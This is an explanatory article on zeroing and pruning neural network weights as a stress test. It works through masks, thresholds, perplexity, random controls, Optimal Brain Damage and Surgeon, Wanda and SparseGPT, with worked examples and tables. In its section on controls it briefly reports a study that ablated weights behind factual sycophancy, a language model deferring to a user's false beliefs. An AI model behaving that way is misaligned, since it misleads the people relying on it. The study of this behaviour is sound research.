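# Pruning and zeroing network weights as a stress test

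## What zeroing a weight is and how the test is run

A neural network multiplies numbers by weights, also called parameters, and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Pruning means zeroing or deleting many weights according to some rule, usually to get a smaller network that works about as well as the original. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 81 papers on pruning in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* and dated the practice to the late 1980s.

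Zeroing weights can also serve as a test. If zeroing a tenth of the weights leaves accuracy on a task unchanged, the network can do that task without them. If accuracy collapses, at least some of those weights mattered. The test needs a copy of the weights and a way to score the network, but no further training, so it takes little more compute than running the network a few extra times.

### Weights, layers and activations

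A layer turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each output, it multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds up the products. The weights therefore form a matrix, which can have one row per output and one column per input. Most networks then pass each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without such a function between them, two layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

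A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Setting a weight to zero, which researchers also call ablation, removes its contribution, because its product with any incoming activation is then zero. By contrast, a fault in computer memory, such as a bit flip, usually leaves a wrong number where the weight was.

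### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. Each block of the model then adds an update to the list, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream after any block as the starting list plus all the updates so far. Blocks pass information to each other only through this stream, so changing one update can affect everything computed afterwards.

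Attention heads move information between positions in the text. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head assigns a share of its attention to each position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The shares depend on the head's query and key weights, and its value and output weights determine what it copies.

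The feed-forward block works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = g(x · W_in) · W_out

W_in turns the 768 numbers into a longer list (3,072 in small GPT-2), and the nonlinear function g turns that list into the activations of the block's neurons. W_out, the down projection, shortens the list back to 768 entries, which are added to the stream. Each weight in the down projection sets how much one neuron's activation adds to one entry of the stream. Many newer models add a third matrix that gates the neurons, but their down projection works the same way.

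After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

A layer in a mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, where an ordinary transformer has one. A small router sends each token through only a few of them. An expert's weights affect only the tokens sent to it, so the measured drop in performance from zeroing one of those weights depends heavily on the test text.

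### The procedure, with numbers

Blalock and colleagues write a pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′). Here x is the input, W′ holds the weights, and M is a mask: a grid of the same shape that contains only ones and zeros. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The prime allows for weights that retraining has altered; with no retraining, W′ is just the original W. The test then runs like this:

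1. Score every weight. The simplest score is its magnitude, meaning its absolute value. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) used second derivatives to predict what each deletion would cost, and activation-aware scores also count the size of the numbers that a weight multiplies.
2. Choose a sparsity, which is the share of weights to zero, and find the threshold that produces it.
3. Build the mask, with a zero for each weight below the threshold and a one for each of the others.
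4. Multiply the weights by the mask.
5. Run the masked network on test data and record how well it does.
6. Restore the original weights.
7. Repeat at the next sparsity.

Take a layer with two outputs and three inputs, and suppose that the network answers "cat" if the top output is larger and "dog" if the bottom one is. At 50% sparsity any threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 removes the three smallest weights:

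```
weights W                 mask M       M ⊙ W
 0.90   -0.10    0.40     1  0  1      0.90   0      0.40
-0.05    0.60   -0.30     0  1  0      0      0.60   0
```

For the input (1, 2, 3), the intact layer gives a cat score of 0.9 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.9 and a dog score of −0.05 + 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.25. The full sweep looks like this:

| Weights at zero | Sparsity | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
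| none | 0% | 1.90 | 0.25 | cat |
| −0.05 | 17% | 1.90 | 0.30 | cat |
| also −0.10 | 33% | 2.10 | 0.30 | cat |
| also −0.30 | 50% | 2.10 | 1.20 | cat |
| also 0.40 | 67% | 0.90 | 1.20 | dog |
| also 0.60 | 83% | 0.90 | 0.00 | cat |

Zeroing the −0.30 weight moves the dog score by 0.9, although the weight is only the third smallest, because it multiplies an input of 3. Magnitude alone misses this effect, which is the argument for using activation-aware scores. The right answer also returns when 83% of the weights are zeroed, but only by luck, because the last removal wipes out the dog score. Averaging over thousands of inputs evens out most such accidents. Not all improvement is accidental, though, as Blalock and colleagues found that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy.

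Step 6 makes no difference in this example, since the three smallest weights include the two smallest whether or not those two are restored in between. It matters for random masks, where each sparsity should get a fresh draw, and for scores based on activations, which change once weights are zeroed.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a network has two layers with four weights each. The magnitudes in layer A are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12, and those in layer B are 0.05, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. A fixed threshold of 0.10 zeroes 75% of layer A and 25% of layer B, which is half of the network's weights. If training had produced weights ten times as large, the same threshold would have zeroed none of them.

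A percentile threshold avoids this. The experimenter chooses what share of the weights to remove, sorts the magnitudes, and cuts at the value that gives that share. The weights can be sorted within each layer or across the whole network. *DeepCuts* (2022) writes both rules as masks. In the per-layer mask, a weight gets a one if it ranks in the top q of its own tensor (a layer's block of weights), and in the global mask, if it ranks in the top q of all parameters. In the example, a per-layer cut at 50% removes 0.02 and 0.04 from A, and 0.05 and 0.30 from B, so it removes a weight of 0.30 but keeps one of 0.07. A global cut at 50% removes the four smallest of the eight weights, so A again loses three and B loses one.

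*Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) treats this unevenness as an advantage, because layers reach different sparsities without manual tuning. *Pruning Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious about using a single threshold across layers and reweights the weights before pooling them. When Blalock and colleagues pruned ResNet-18, an image classifier, global thresholds gave higher accuracy than layerwise thresholds for a given number of remaining weights, but lower accuracy for a given saving in computation.

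Using a global cut changes what the stress-test curve measures, because the cut removes more weights from layers whose weights are small and can zero nearly all of one layer. A sudden collapse in performance may then come from that layer alone, while the rest of the network still works.

### Perplexity and other measures

The standard measure for a language model is perplexity. The model reads a text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

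perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. The losses are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. If damage cuts the probability of the last token from 0.25 to 0.0001 and changes nothing else, perplexity rises to about 28. A few very bad predictions can dominate the figure, which has no upper limit. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of exactly 50,000, and a model that gave the correct tokens even lower probabilities would have a higher one.

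Multiple-choice accuracy can make the same damage look much smaller. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that removing a tiny fraction of the weights in OLMo-7B, an open language model, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. To get such a question right, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones, and that ordering can stay the same even when the model can no longer write a sentence. Similarly, in the toy layer above, the dog score had nearly quintupled at 50% sparsity, but the answer had not changed.

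The amount of pruning also needs a definition. Blalock and colleagues found that "Pruned%" meant the share of weights removed in some papers and the share remaining in others. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the new size. A ratio of 4 corresponds to a sparsity of 75%.

### Single weights or whole parts, with or without retraining

The example used unstructured removal, which zeroes individual weights wherever they are in the network. Structured removal takes out whole neurons, attention heads or layers, which makes it easier to speed up the network on ordinary hardware. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity zeroes two weights in every group of four.

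Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) used structured pruning on GPT-2 in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*. To remove an attention head, they zeroed its slices of the query, key and value matrices and the matching rows of the output matrix. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, so each head works with 64 of the 768 dimensions, and removing one zeroes 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights. To remove a neuron, they zeroed its column in W_in and its row in W_out, a total of 1,536 weights. Both procedures remove large weights along with small ones, which helps to explain why structured methods are more prone to drops in accuracy when the network isn't retrained, a pattern that *SpenseGPT* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

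The stress test removes weights in one shot, with no training afterwards, to show how far the network relied on them. In compression, engineers usually prune a trained network, train it further to repair the damage, and often repeat both steps several times. A result after retraining therefore shows what the surviving weights can learn to do. *Small LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme case. One pruned model had a perplexity of 24,686.5 on C4, a collection of web text, immediately after the removal. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it was about as good as the other models that had lost half their weights.

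### Controls

The standard control for a pruning test is to remove the same share of the network at random, because removing any 5% might do as much harm as removing the 5% with the lowest magnitude. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) ran this comparison on GPT-2's feed-forward groups. Removing the lowest-magnitude 5% raised perplexity by 18.92%, while removing a random 5% raised it by 11.94%, give or take 4.35 points. At 3%, the increases were 8.76% and 7.23%, a difference well within the random spread. For these groups, small magnitude did not indicate that a group was unimportant, and at 5% choosing by magnitude looks worse than choosing at random.

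A purely random set of weights can be a poor control. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed 1,000 weights they had identified as supporting factual sycophancy, a language model's deference to a user's false beliefs. These were about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. A purely random draw would mostly have landed on unremarkable weights in other matrices, so any difference in effect might have come from magnitude or location. They therefore drew control weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices. Zeroing these controls left general performance largely unchanged, so losing 1,000 weights of that kind does no broad harm by itself.

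Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a looser control. Their magnitude rule ranked heads across the entire model, while their random rule removed a fixed share from each layer. A difference in results could therefore come from which heads were removed or from which layers lost them. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) offers a way to separate these causes by keeping the number of surviving weights in each layer fixed and randomly choosing again which ones survive. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) shuffled masks within the layers of a small image network and found that, for methods that prune before training, this reduced accuracy only at the highest sparsities, if at all. For magnitude pruning after training, accuracy began to fall at much lower sparsities.

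The other common control reverses the ranking and removes the largest weights first. If a ranking does equally well in reverse, it carries no information about which weights matter. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, compared all three orders, without retraining, on networks that classify small images such as handwritten digits. When the largest weights were removed first, accuracy fell almost immediately and reached its minimum somewhere between 1% and 10% removed. Random removal lowered accuracy gradually, to a minimum at around 80%. Removing the smallest weights first reduced accuracy only slightly even at 80%, but it fell steeply after that.

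The contrast is very clear, but the percentages come from unusual networks. Their main layers had only 1% of the possible connections from the start. Each round of training also replaced the weakest connections with new ones, so some of the smallest weights at the end belonged to connections that had barely been trained.

### Reading the curve

The purpose of the test is to plot performance against sparsity. People usually read a flat stretch of the curve as redundancy (the network has more weights than the task needs) and a steep fall as dependence on the weights just removed. The point where the fall begins is called the knee.

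Finding it takes enough points in the right places. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, zeroed the smallest weights of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, using one global threshold. On WikiText-2, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, they measured these perplexities:

| Sparsity | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.2 | 93.8 | 333 | 4,472 | over 1,000,000 |

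The curve here has almost no flat stretch, and its knee lies at around 20 to 30% sparsity. Blalock and colleagues advise at least five points per curve and suggest compression ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. That grid is sensible for image networks with retraining, but it starts at 50% sparsity, so all its points would have fallen in the region where this Gemma model was already wrecked. Repeating runs also matters most near the knee. In one of Blalock and colleagues' experiments with an image network, two random seeds at the same compression gave accuracies of 0.88 and 0.61.

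A flat stretch shows that the network can do without the weights in question on that test, but the intact network may still have used them. In the toy layer, the −0.10 weight lowered the cat score by 0.2, but the score was high enough that this didn't change the answer. Larger networks can also contain backups. GPT-2 has a well-studied group of attention heads that pick the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe backup heads in this group that compensate when the main ones fail. Removing a main head may therefore hardly change the score, even though the network was using that head. If the backups are removed as well, the score may drop sharply, so two sets of weights that are each dispensable alone may not be dispensable together. A weight that matters only for French or for arithmetic will also appear unused on a test that contains neither.

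Steep falls also need careful interpretation, because the blocks after the gap receive numbers unlike any they received in training and can fail for that reason even when most of what the network learned is still there. This seems to have happened to the model with a perplexity above 24,000. *Small LLMs* attributes the figure to a residual stream left badly scaled by the choice of channels to cut, and the model recovered with retraining.

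## Optimal Brain Damage (1989): predicting what a deletion costs

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) introduced a way to estimate the effect of deleting each weight in a network, for all the weights at once, without deleting any of them. Measuring these effects exactly would mean zeroing each weight in turn and rerunning the test data each time, which was impractical in the late 1980s for a network with thousands of weights. The three researchers worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories on a network that read handwritten zip codes. They wanted to shrink it because a network with too many weights for its training data tends to do badly on new examples.

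### Removing whole units

In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky had asked a similar question about whole units (neurons and inputs). They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In one experiment they trained a small network to produce an output that always matched input A. Inputs B, C and D had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the output. The trained network's weights for the four inputs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which roughly follow the correlations. Yet the relevance of A was 5.36 and that of the other three was close to zero, so removing B would barely have changed the error despite its sizeable weight.

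To avoid a separate pass for every unit, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, where 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 removes it. They then calculated how fast the error changes as the coefficient moves away from 1, and extrapolated linearly to 0.

Estimating a unit's importance from the slope of the error works badly with squared error, because the slope shrinks towards zero as the network's outputs approach their targets, however important the unit is. One of Mozer and Smolensky's networks had a hidden unit for a rule that covered fifteen of the sixteen possible inputs and another for the single exception. With squared error, the estimate was slightly higher for the exception unit (0.033) than for the rule unit (0.029). They switched to absolute error for the estimate, which gave 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Le Cun and colleagues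 kept squared error and used its curvature instead of its slope.

### Deriving the score

The saliency of a weight is the change in training loss that deleting it causes. To predict it, Le Cun and colleagues approximated the loss E near the trained weights with a Taylor series. If each weight wᵢ changes by Δwᵢ, the loss changes by

ΔE = Σ gᵢ·Δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ·Δwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ·Δwᵢ·Δwⱼ + higher-order terms

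where the third sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss in weight i, and hᵢᵢ is its curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. The cross term hᵢⱼ describes how the slope in one weight changes when another weight moves. All the h values together form a square matrix, the Hessian.

Three approximations cut this down to something that a computer of the time could handle:

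- **The slopes are zero.** Training moves the weights downhill until no small step lowers the loss. If the loss still sloped in some weight, a small step one way or the other would lower it, so at a minimum every gᵢ is zero. Real training usually stops a little short of this point.
- **The cross terms don't matter.** The Hessian of the digit network had about 6.5 million entries, but the diagonal ones, the hᵢᵢ, took about as much work as an ordinary gradient. Ignoring the rest amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone.
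- **The higher-order terms don't matter.** This treats the loss as a parabola all the way from the trained value of a weight down to zero.

Zeroing a weight changes it by Δw = −w, so the only surviving term gives

s = h·w² / 2

Magnitude alone gives the same ranking only if every weight has the same curvature. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 100, and another is 1 with a curvature of 0.2. The predicted increase in error is 100 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.5 for deleting the small weight and 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.1 for deleting the large one. Magnitude pruning would delete the small weight first, even though that does five times as much damage.

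For a linear output whose loss is half the squared error, the curvature in a weight is the average square of its input. In the previous section's toy layer, the weight of −0.30 has an input of 3, so its curvature would be 9. In a deeper network, the curvature also depends on how later layers transform the result. In *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997) calculated saliencies for networks with one hidden layer and one output, assuming that inputs and trained weights behave like independent random numbers. Under that assumption, the saliency of a weight going into a hidden unit is proportional to its square times the square of the weight coming out of that unit. For the weights between the hidden units and the output, ranking by magnitude gives the same order as ranking by saliency.

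### The digit network and its curves

The test network had 2,578 parameters but about 100,000 connections, because many connections shared a parameter. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues describe its design in a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. The network's first layer slides four small detectors across the image, and each detector uses its own 26 parameters at 576 positions. Zeroing one of these parameters therefore cuts up to 576 connections. The intact network misread 3.4% of the test digits. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives about 9,300 training and 3,350 test examples, but the companion paper gives 9,840 and 2,707. The first pair may be a mistake, since it closely matches the companion paper's totals for handwritten digits (9,298) and printed digits (3,349).

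The full procedure was to train the network, calculate the saliencies, delete some of the lowest-saliency parameters, retrain, and repeat. Le Cun and colleagues plotted the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale against the number of parameters left. Deleting by saliency raised the error much less than deleting by magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

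They also compared the actual error with the theory's prediction, the sum of the deleted parameters' saliencies. The two curves agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the network, and then diverged. The agreement shows that the formula predicted the effect of the first 800 deletions, not that those deletions were harmless. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the divergence to the terms they had dropped. The higher-order terms grow as the deletions reach larger weights. The cross terms grow with the number of deletions because each pair of deleted weights adds one, and the number of pairs rises from 45 for ten deletions to 319,600 for 800.

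When the network was retrained after deletions, its error on both training and test digits stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, close to 60% of the network, had been removed. The error was higher without retraining. Only the curve without retraining is a stress test, so the 60% figure does not show how many parameters the trained network could lose without further training.

The network was also not especially oversized to begin with, because Le Cun and colleagues had already used saliencies to redesign an earlier version with about 10,000 parameters, making it four times smaller. During that redesign, they charted the larger network's saliencies, found that big groups of parameters were expendable, and removed its entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network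 misclassified fewer test digits. The size of the damage depended heavily on the measure, as it does with perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy.

### Why the costs of single deletions do not add up

As a simple example, suppose a network has two weights, an output of w1 + w2 and a target of 2. Its loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)² / 2, and training has ended at w1 = w2 = 1, where the loss is zero. The curvature in each weight is 1, so the formula gives each a saliency of 0.5. Deleting one weight lowers the output to 1 and raises the loss to 0.5, exactly as predicted. Deleting both lowers the output to 0 and raises the loss to 2, twice the predicted total of 1, because the formula leaves out the cross term between the two weights, which adds the other 1.

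Cross terms can also make the prediction too high. If the output is w1 − w2 and the target is 0, deleting either weight costs 0.5, but deleting both costs nothing, because the two weights had been cancelling each other. And if the output is max(w1, w2) with a target of 1, either weight can go free of charge, but not both:

| Output | Target | Cost of deleting one | Sum of the two single costs | Cost of deleting both |
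|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 + w2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| w1 − w2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| max(w1, w2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the linear examples, the Hessian is enough to correctly predict how much deleting several weights together increases the loss. The cross term between two weights is the average product of their inputs, so it is large when the inputs rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels often do.

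The maximum is harder, because when one weight is deleted, the other sets the output. At w1 = w2 the second derivatives do not exist. Lowering w2 to 0.9 avoids that problem, but the curvature in w1 is then 1, and the formula predicts that deleting w1 will raise the loss by 0.5. The output actually drops only from 1 to 0.9, which raises the loss by 0.005. Curvature describes small changes around the current weights, and for small changes w2 has no effect. Backup attention heads in a transformer could make a curvature-based score wrong in much the same way.

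Retraining also changes the effect of a deletion. In the w1 + w2 example, deleting w1 and then raising w2 to 2 brings the loss back to zero. However, w2 now produces the whole output, and deleting it as well would raise the loss by 2. A retrained network can therefore match the original's performance and still depend much more on each remaining weight.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight at a time and adjusts all the others to make up for the loss as well as possible. They minimised the quadratic approximation of the loss subject to the condition that weight i ends at zero. The resulting cost is

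Lᵢ = wᵢ² / (2·[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

and every other weight changes by

Δwⱼ = −wᵢ·[H⁻¹]ⱼᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If all the cross terms are zero, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is simply 1/hᵢᵢ, and the cost reduces to the Optimal Brain Damage score. Otherwise the cost is the same or lower, because the other weights can absorb some of the damage.

For w1 + w2, the Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork make it invertible by adding a small constant, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to the diagonal. With 10⁻⁴, the formula predicts that deleting w1 will increase the error by about 0.0001, and it raises w2 by 0.9999, almost exactly the right correction. For w1 − w2, it lowers the surviving weight almost to zero, which effectively removes both weights with almost no increase in error.

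Hassibi and Stork tested the three rules on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the task, and retraining could not fix the other two. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the experiment from different starting weights, the older rules sometimes selected the correct weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

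On the three MONK's problems, which are small logic-based benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. Hassibi and Stork also report that every Hessian they examined had large cross terms, often comparable to the diagonal ones. These terms are direct evidence against the approximation in Optimal Brain Damage, although most of the evidence comes from tiny networks, where one bad deletion is easy to notice.

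In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues show where the improved formula also fails. They pruned a network of 64 weights that sorted noisy data into two categories. After the first few deletions, Optimal Brain Surgeon had a lower training error than Optimal Brain Damage, even though they retrained the Optimal Brain Damage network after every deletion. It kept that lead until the 24th deletion, then did badly. The researchers suggest that the quadratic approximation had broken down by then. In a network that controlled a photocopier, cutting 65 weights to 34 with Optimal Brain Surgeon left the test error at about 0.012, while Optimal Brain Damage with retraining nearly doubled it to 0.023.

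Optimal Brain Surgeon takes a lot of computation and memory because the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of weights. A model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Later methods therefore work on smaller pieces, such as one layer at a time. SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, builds on this work.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon* also still chooses its deletions one by one. It adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, but it does not search for the set of weights whose joint removal would increase the loss least. *Fast as CHITA* (2023) makes this criticism of the whole family of methods. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) tried to fix the problem by starting with a set of weights to delete and repeatedly swapping weights in and out of the set whenever a swap lowered the predicted increase in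 loss from deleting the whole set. They report better results than earlier methods at high sparsity. They also suggest that magnitude pruning may have remained so competitive because the more sophisticated methods scored weights in isolation, ignoring how deletions affect one another.

### Zeroing every weight in a small network

If a network is small enough, the effect of deleting each weight can be measured directly, without an approximation. In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) trained networks to output the sine of their input, then zeroed each weight in turn and measured the error. One network had 180 weights. Another started with identical weights, but they used Mozer and Smolensky's method to remove its least relevant units during training, which left it with 62 weights.

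The larger network coped no better with losing a weight, although they had expected it to. Each network had weights whose loss did severe damage. In the larger one, zeroing any one of several weights raised the error by at least 0.707, which is the error of a network that outputs zero for every input. The important weights in the two networks also matched almost one for one. The extra weights in the larger network were mostly small and did little, so they provided no backup for the large ones.

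Mozer and Smolensky had seemingly found the opposite, since their networks often still met the performance target after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. The difference may come partly from the tasks. Their networks only had to keep each output within some margin of a yes-or-no target, while any change in a sine network's output counts against it.

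## Removing the smallest weights from language models

In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) zeroed the smallest weights in several transformers for text and images. Performance usually stayed almost level until they had removed 30 to 50% of the weights, then fell sharply. They called this turning point the model's essential sparsity.

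### Essential sparsity

Formally, essential sparsity is the point beyond which removing slightly more weights lowers a model's task score to more than 1% below the intact model's. Even a gradually falling curve crosses this threshold, so the definition does not guarantee a sharp knee. The evidence for a knee comes from the shape of the measured curves.

Jaiswal and colleagues describe the removal as "one-shot without re-training", but in most of their experiments they fine-tuned the surviving weights on each task afterward. For MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, this meant three passes over about 393,000 examples. The figure of 30 to 50% therefore comes mostly from models that were retrained. The exception was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on Llama, which they tested on a set of multiple-choice exams called MMLU without fine-tuning it after the removal. They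 report that it too could lose a large share of its weights with no significant drop in performance.

Bigger models could not always lose a larger share of their weights before performance fell sharply. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind as MNLI, BERT-base performed well until about 60% sparsity, while OPT-1.3B fell sharply beyond 40% despite having about ten times as many weights. Jaiswal and colleagues also tried a rule that takes much more computation, which repeatedly trains the model on the task, removes some of its smallest weights and resets the others. Below 50% sparsity, this rule did no better than the simpler one and kept nearly the same weights. The two masks had a cosine similarity above 96%, compared with about 60% for two random masks at 40% sparsity.

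Without fine-tuning, magnitude removal did much worse on very large models. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) report that on models the size of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, it preserved accuracy only up to 10% of weights removed and failed completely beyond 30%. Their method, also called SparseGPT, removed 50 to 60% of these models' weights with a minor loss of accuracy.

### Why magnitude misleads

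As the toy layer showed, the cost of removing a weight also depends on its input. Suppose a layer turns a list of inputs x into the outputs Wx. Put the removed weights in a matrix D of the same shape as W, with zeros everywhere else. Zeroing them changes the output by −Dx. The squared size of this change, added up over all the outputs, is ‖Dx‖². This equals tr(D x xᵀ Dᵀ), where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only x varies from token to token, so the average over many tokens is

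E‖Dx‖² = tr(D C Dᵀ), with C = E[x xᵀ]

C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal entry Cⱼⱼ is the average square of input j, and Cⱼₖ is the average product of inputs j and k. Written out, the trace is

Σ dᵢⱼ²·Cⱼⱼ + 2·Σ dᵢⱼ·dᵢₖ·Cⱼₖ

where the first sum runs over all the removed weights and the second over all pairs of removed weights that feed the same output.

If C is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the second sum is zero and the first becomes the sum of the squared weights. Removing the smallest weights then changes the output as little as possible. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, call the trace the perturbation energy and point out that removing the smallest weights minimises it only when C is proportional to the identity. This requires every input to have the same average square and any two different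 inputs to have an average product of zero.

In large language models, the inputs that weights multiply can differ greatly in size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, cite an earlier finding that in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activations are around 100 times larger than typical ones. The error from removing a weight depends on the squares of the weight and its input, so a weight of 0.01 that multiplies one of these activations matters about as much as a weight of 1 that multiplies a typical one. Magnitude pruning still removes the 0.01 weight first. Some models have a single weight whose removal makes their text incoherent.

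### Wanda and SparseGPT

Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ lists the values of input j over all the tokens of a calibration text, which is sample text run through the model to measure its activations. The norm ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The squared score equals the squared change in output i from removing that weight alone, summed over the calibration tokens. Wanda uses only the diagonal of C and ignores the off-diagonal entries. Sun and colleagues compare it to running Optimal Brain Damage on each output of a layer separately, with the change in that output replacing the network's loss.

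If an output has two weights, 0.1 and 1.0, whose inputs have norms of 50 and 0.5, magnitude removal deletes the 0.1. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by its input's norm, which gives scores of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it deletes the 1.0. The squared error is 25 when the 0.1 is deleted and 0.25 when the 1.0 is deleted.

SparseGPT also takes the pairs into account. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, it adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, but it works on one layer at a time and tries to preserve that layer's output. Suppose the two inputs in the example tend to rise and fall together, so that their products add up to 20 over the calibration tokens (the maximum for these norms is 50 × 0.5 = 25). The surviving weight can then reproduce part of what the deleted one contributed:

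| Weight deleted | Squared error, no correction | Best value for the other weight | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.0 becomes 9.0 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 becomes 0.108 | 0.09 |

The full calculation would be too slow for a layer with thousands of inputs, so SparseGPT takes shortcuts. According to *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026), it processes the columns of a weight matrix from left to right in blocks. In each block, it chooses which weights to delete and adjusts the weights it has not yet processed to compensate for the error. By the last blocks, few weights are left to adjust.

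Su and Wang also measured how much the output of one attention matrix in Llama 2 7B changed at 70% sparsity. The relative error was 0.22 with magnitude removal, 0.14 with Wanda and 0.088 with SparseGPT, the order the derivation suggests.

SparseGPT's correction is a drawback in a stress test because it changes the surviving weights, so the curve measures the combined effect of removal and repair. Wanda avoids this by leaving those weights unchanged.

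Unlike ordinary magnitude removal, Wanda also ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of weights from each output. Sun and colleagues found that in language models this grouping worked better than ranking across a whole layer, even when they scored weights by magnitude alone. They found no such advantage in image classifiers.

### Perplexity curves

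Besides the magnitude curve for Gemma 3 1B already described, Borobia and colleagues measured perplexity under Wanda and for two other small language models. A dash marks a sparsity with no reported value:

| Model | Rule | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude | 17.7 | – | – | – | 2,583 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda | 17.7 | – | 20.9 | – | 53.1 | – |
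| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 410 | – | 2,359 | – | 303,290 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 410 | – | 489 | – | 904 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 64.2 | 93.8 | 333 | 4,472 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 64.2 | 286 | 822 | 9,315 | 34,020 | 110,751 |

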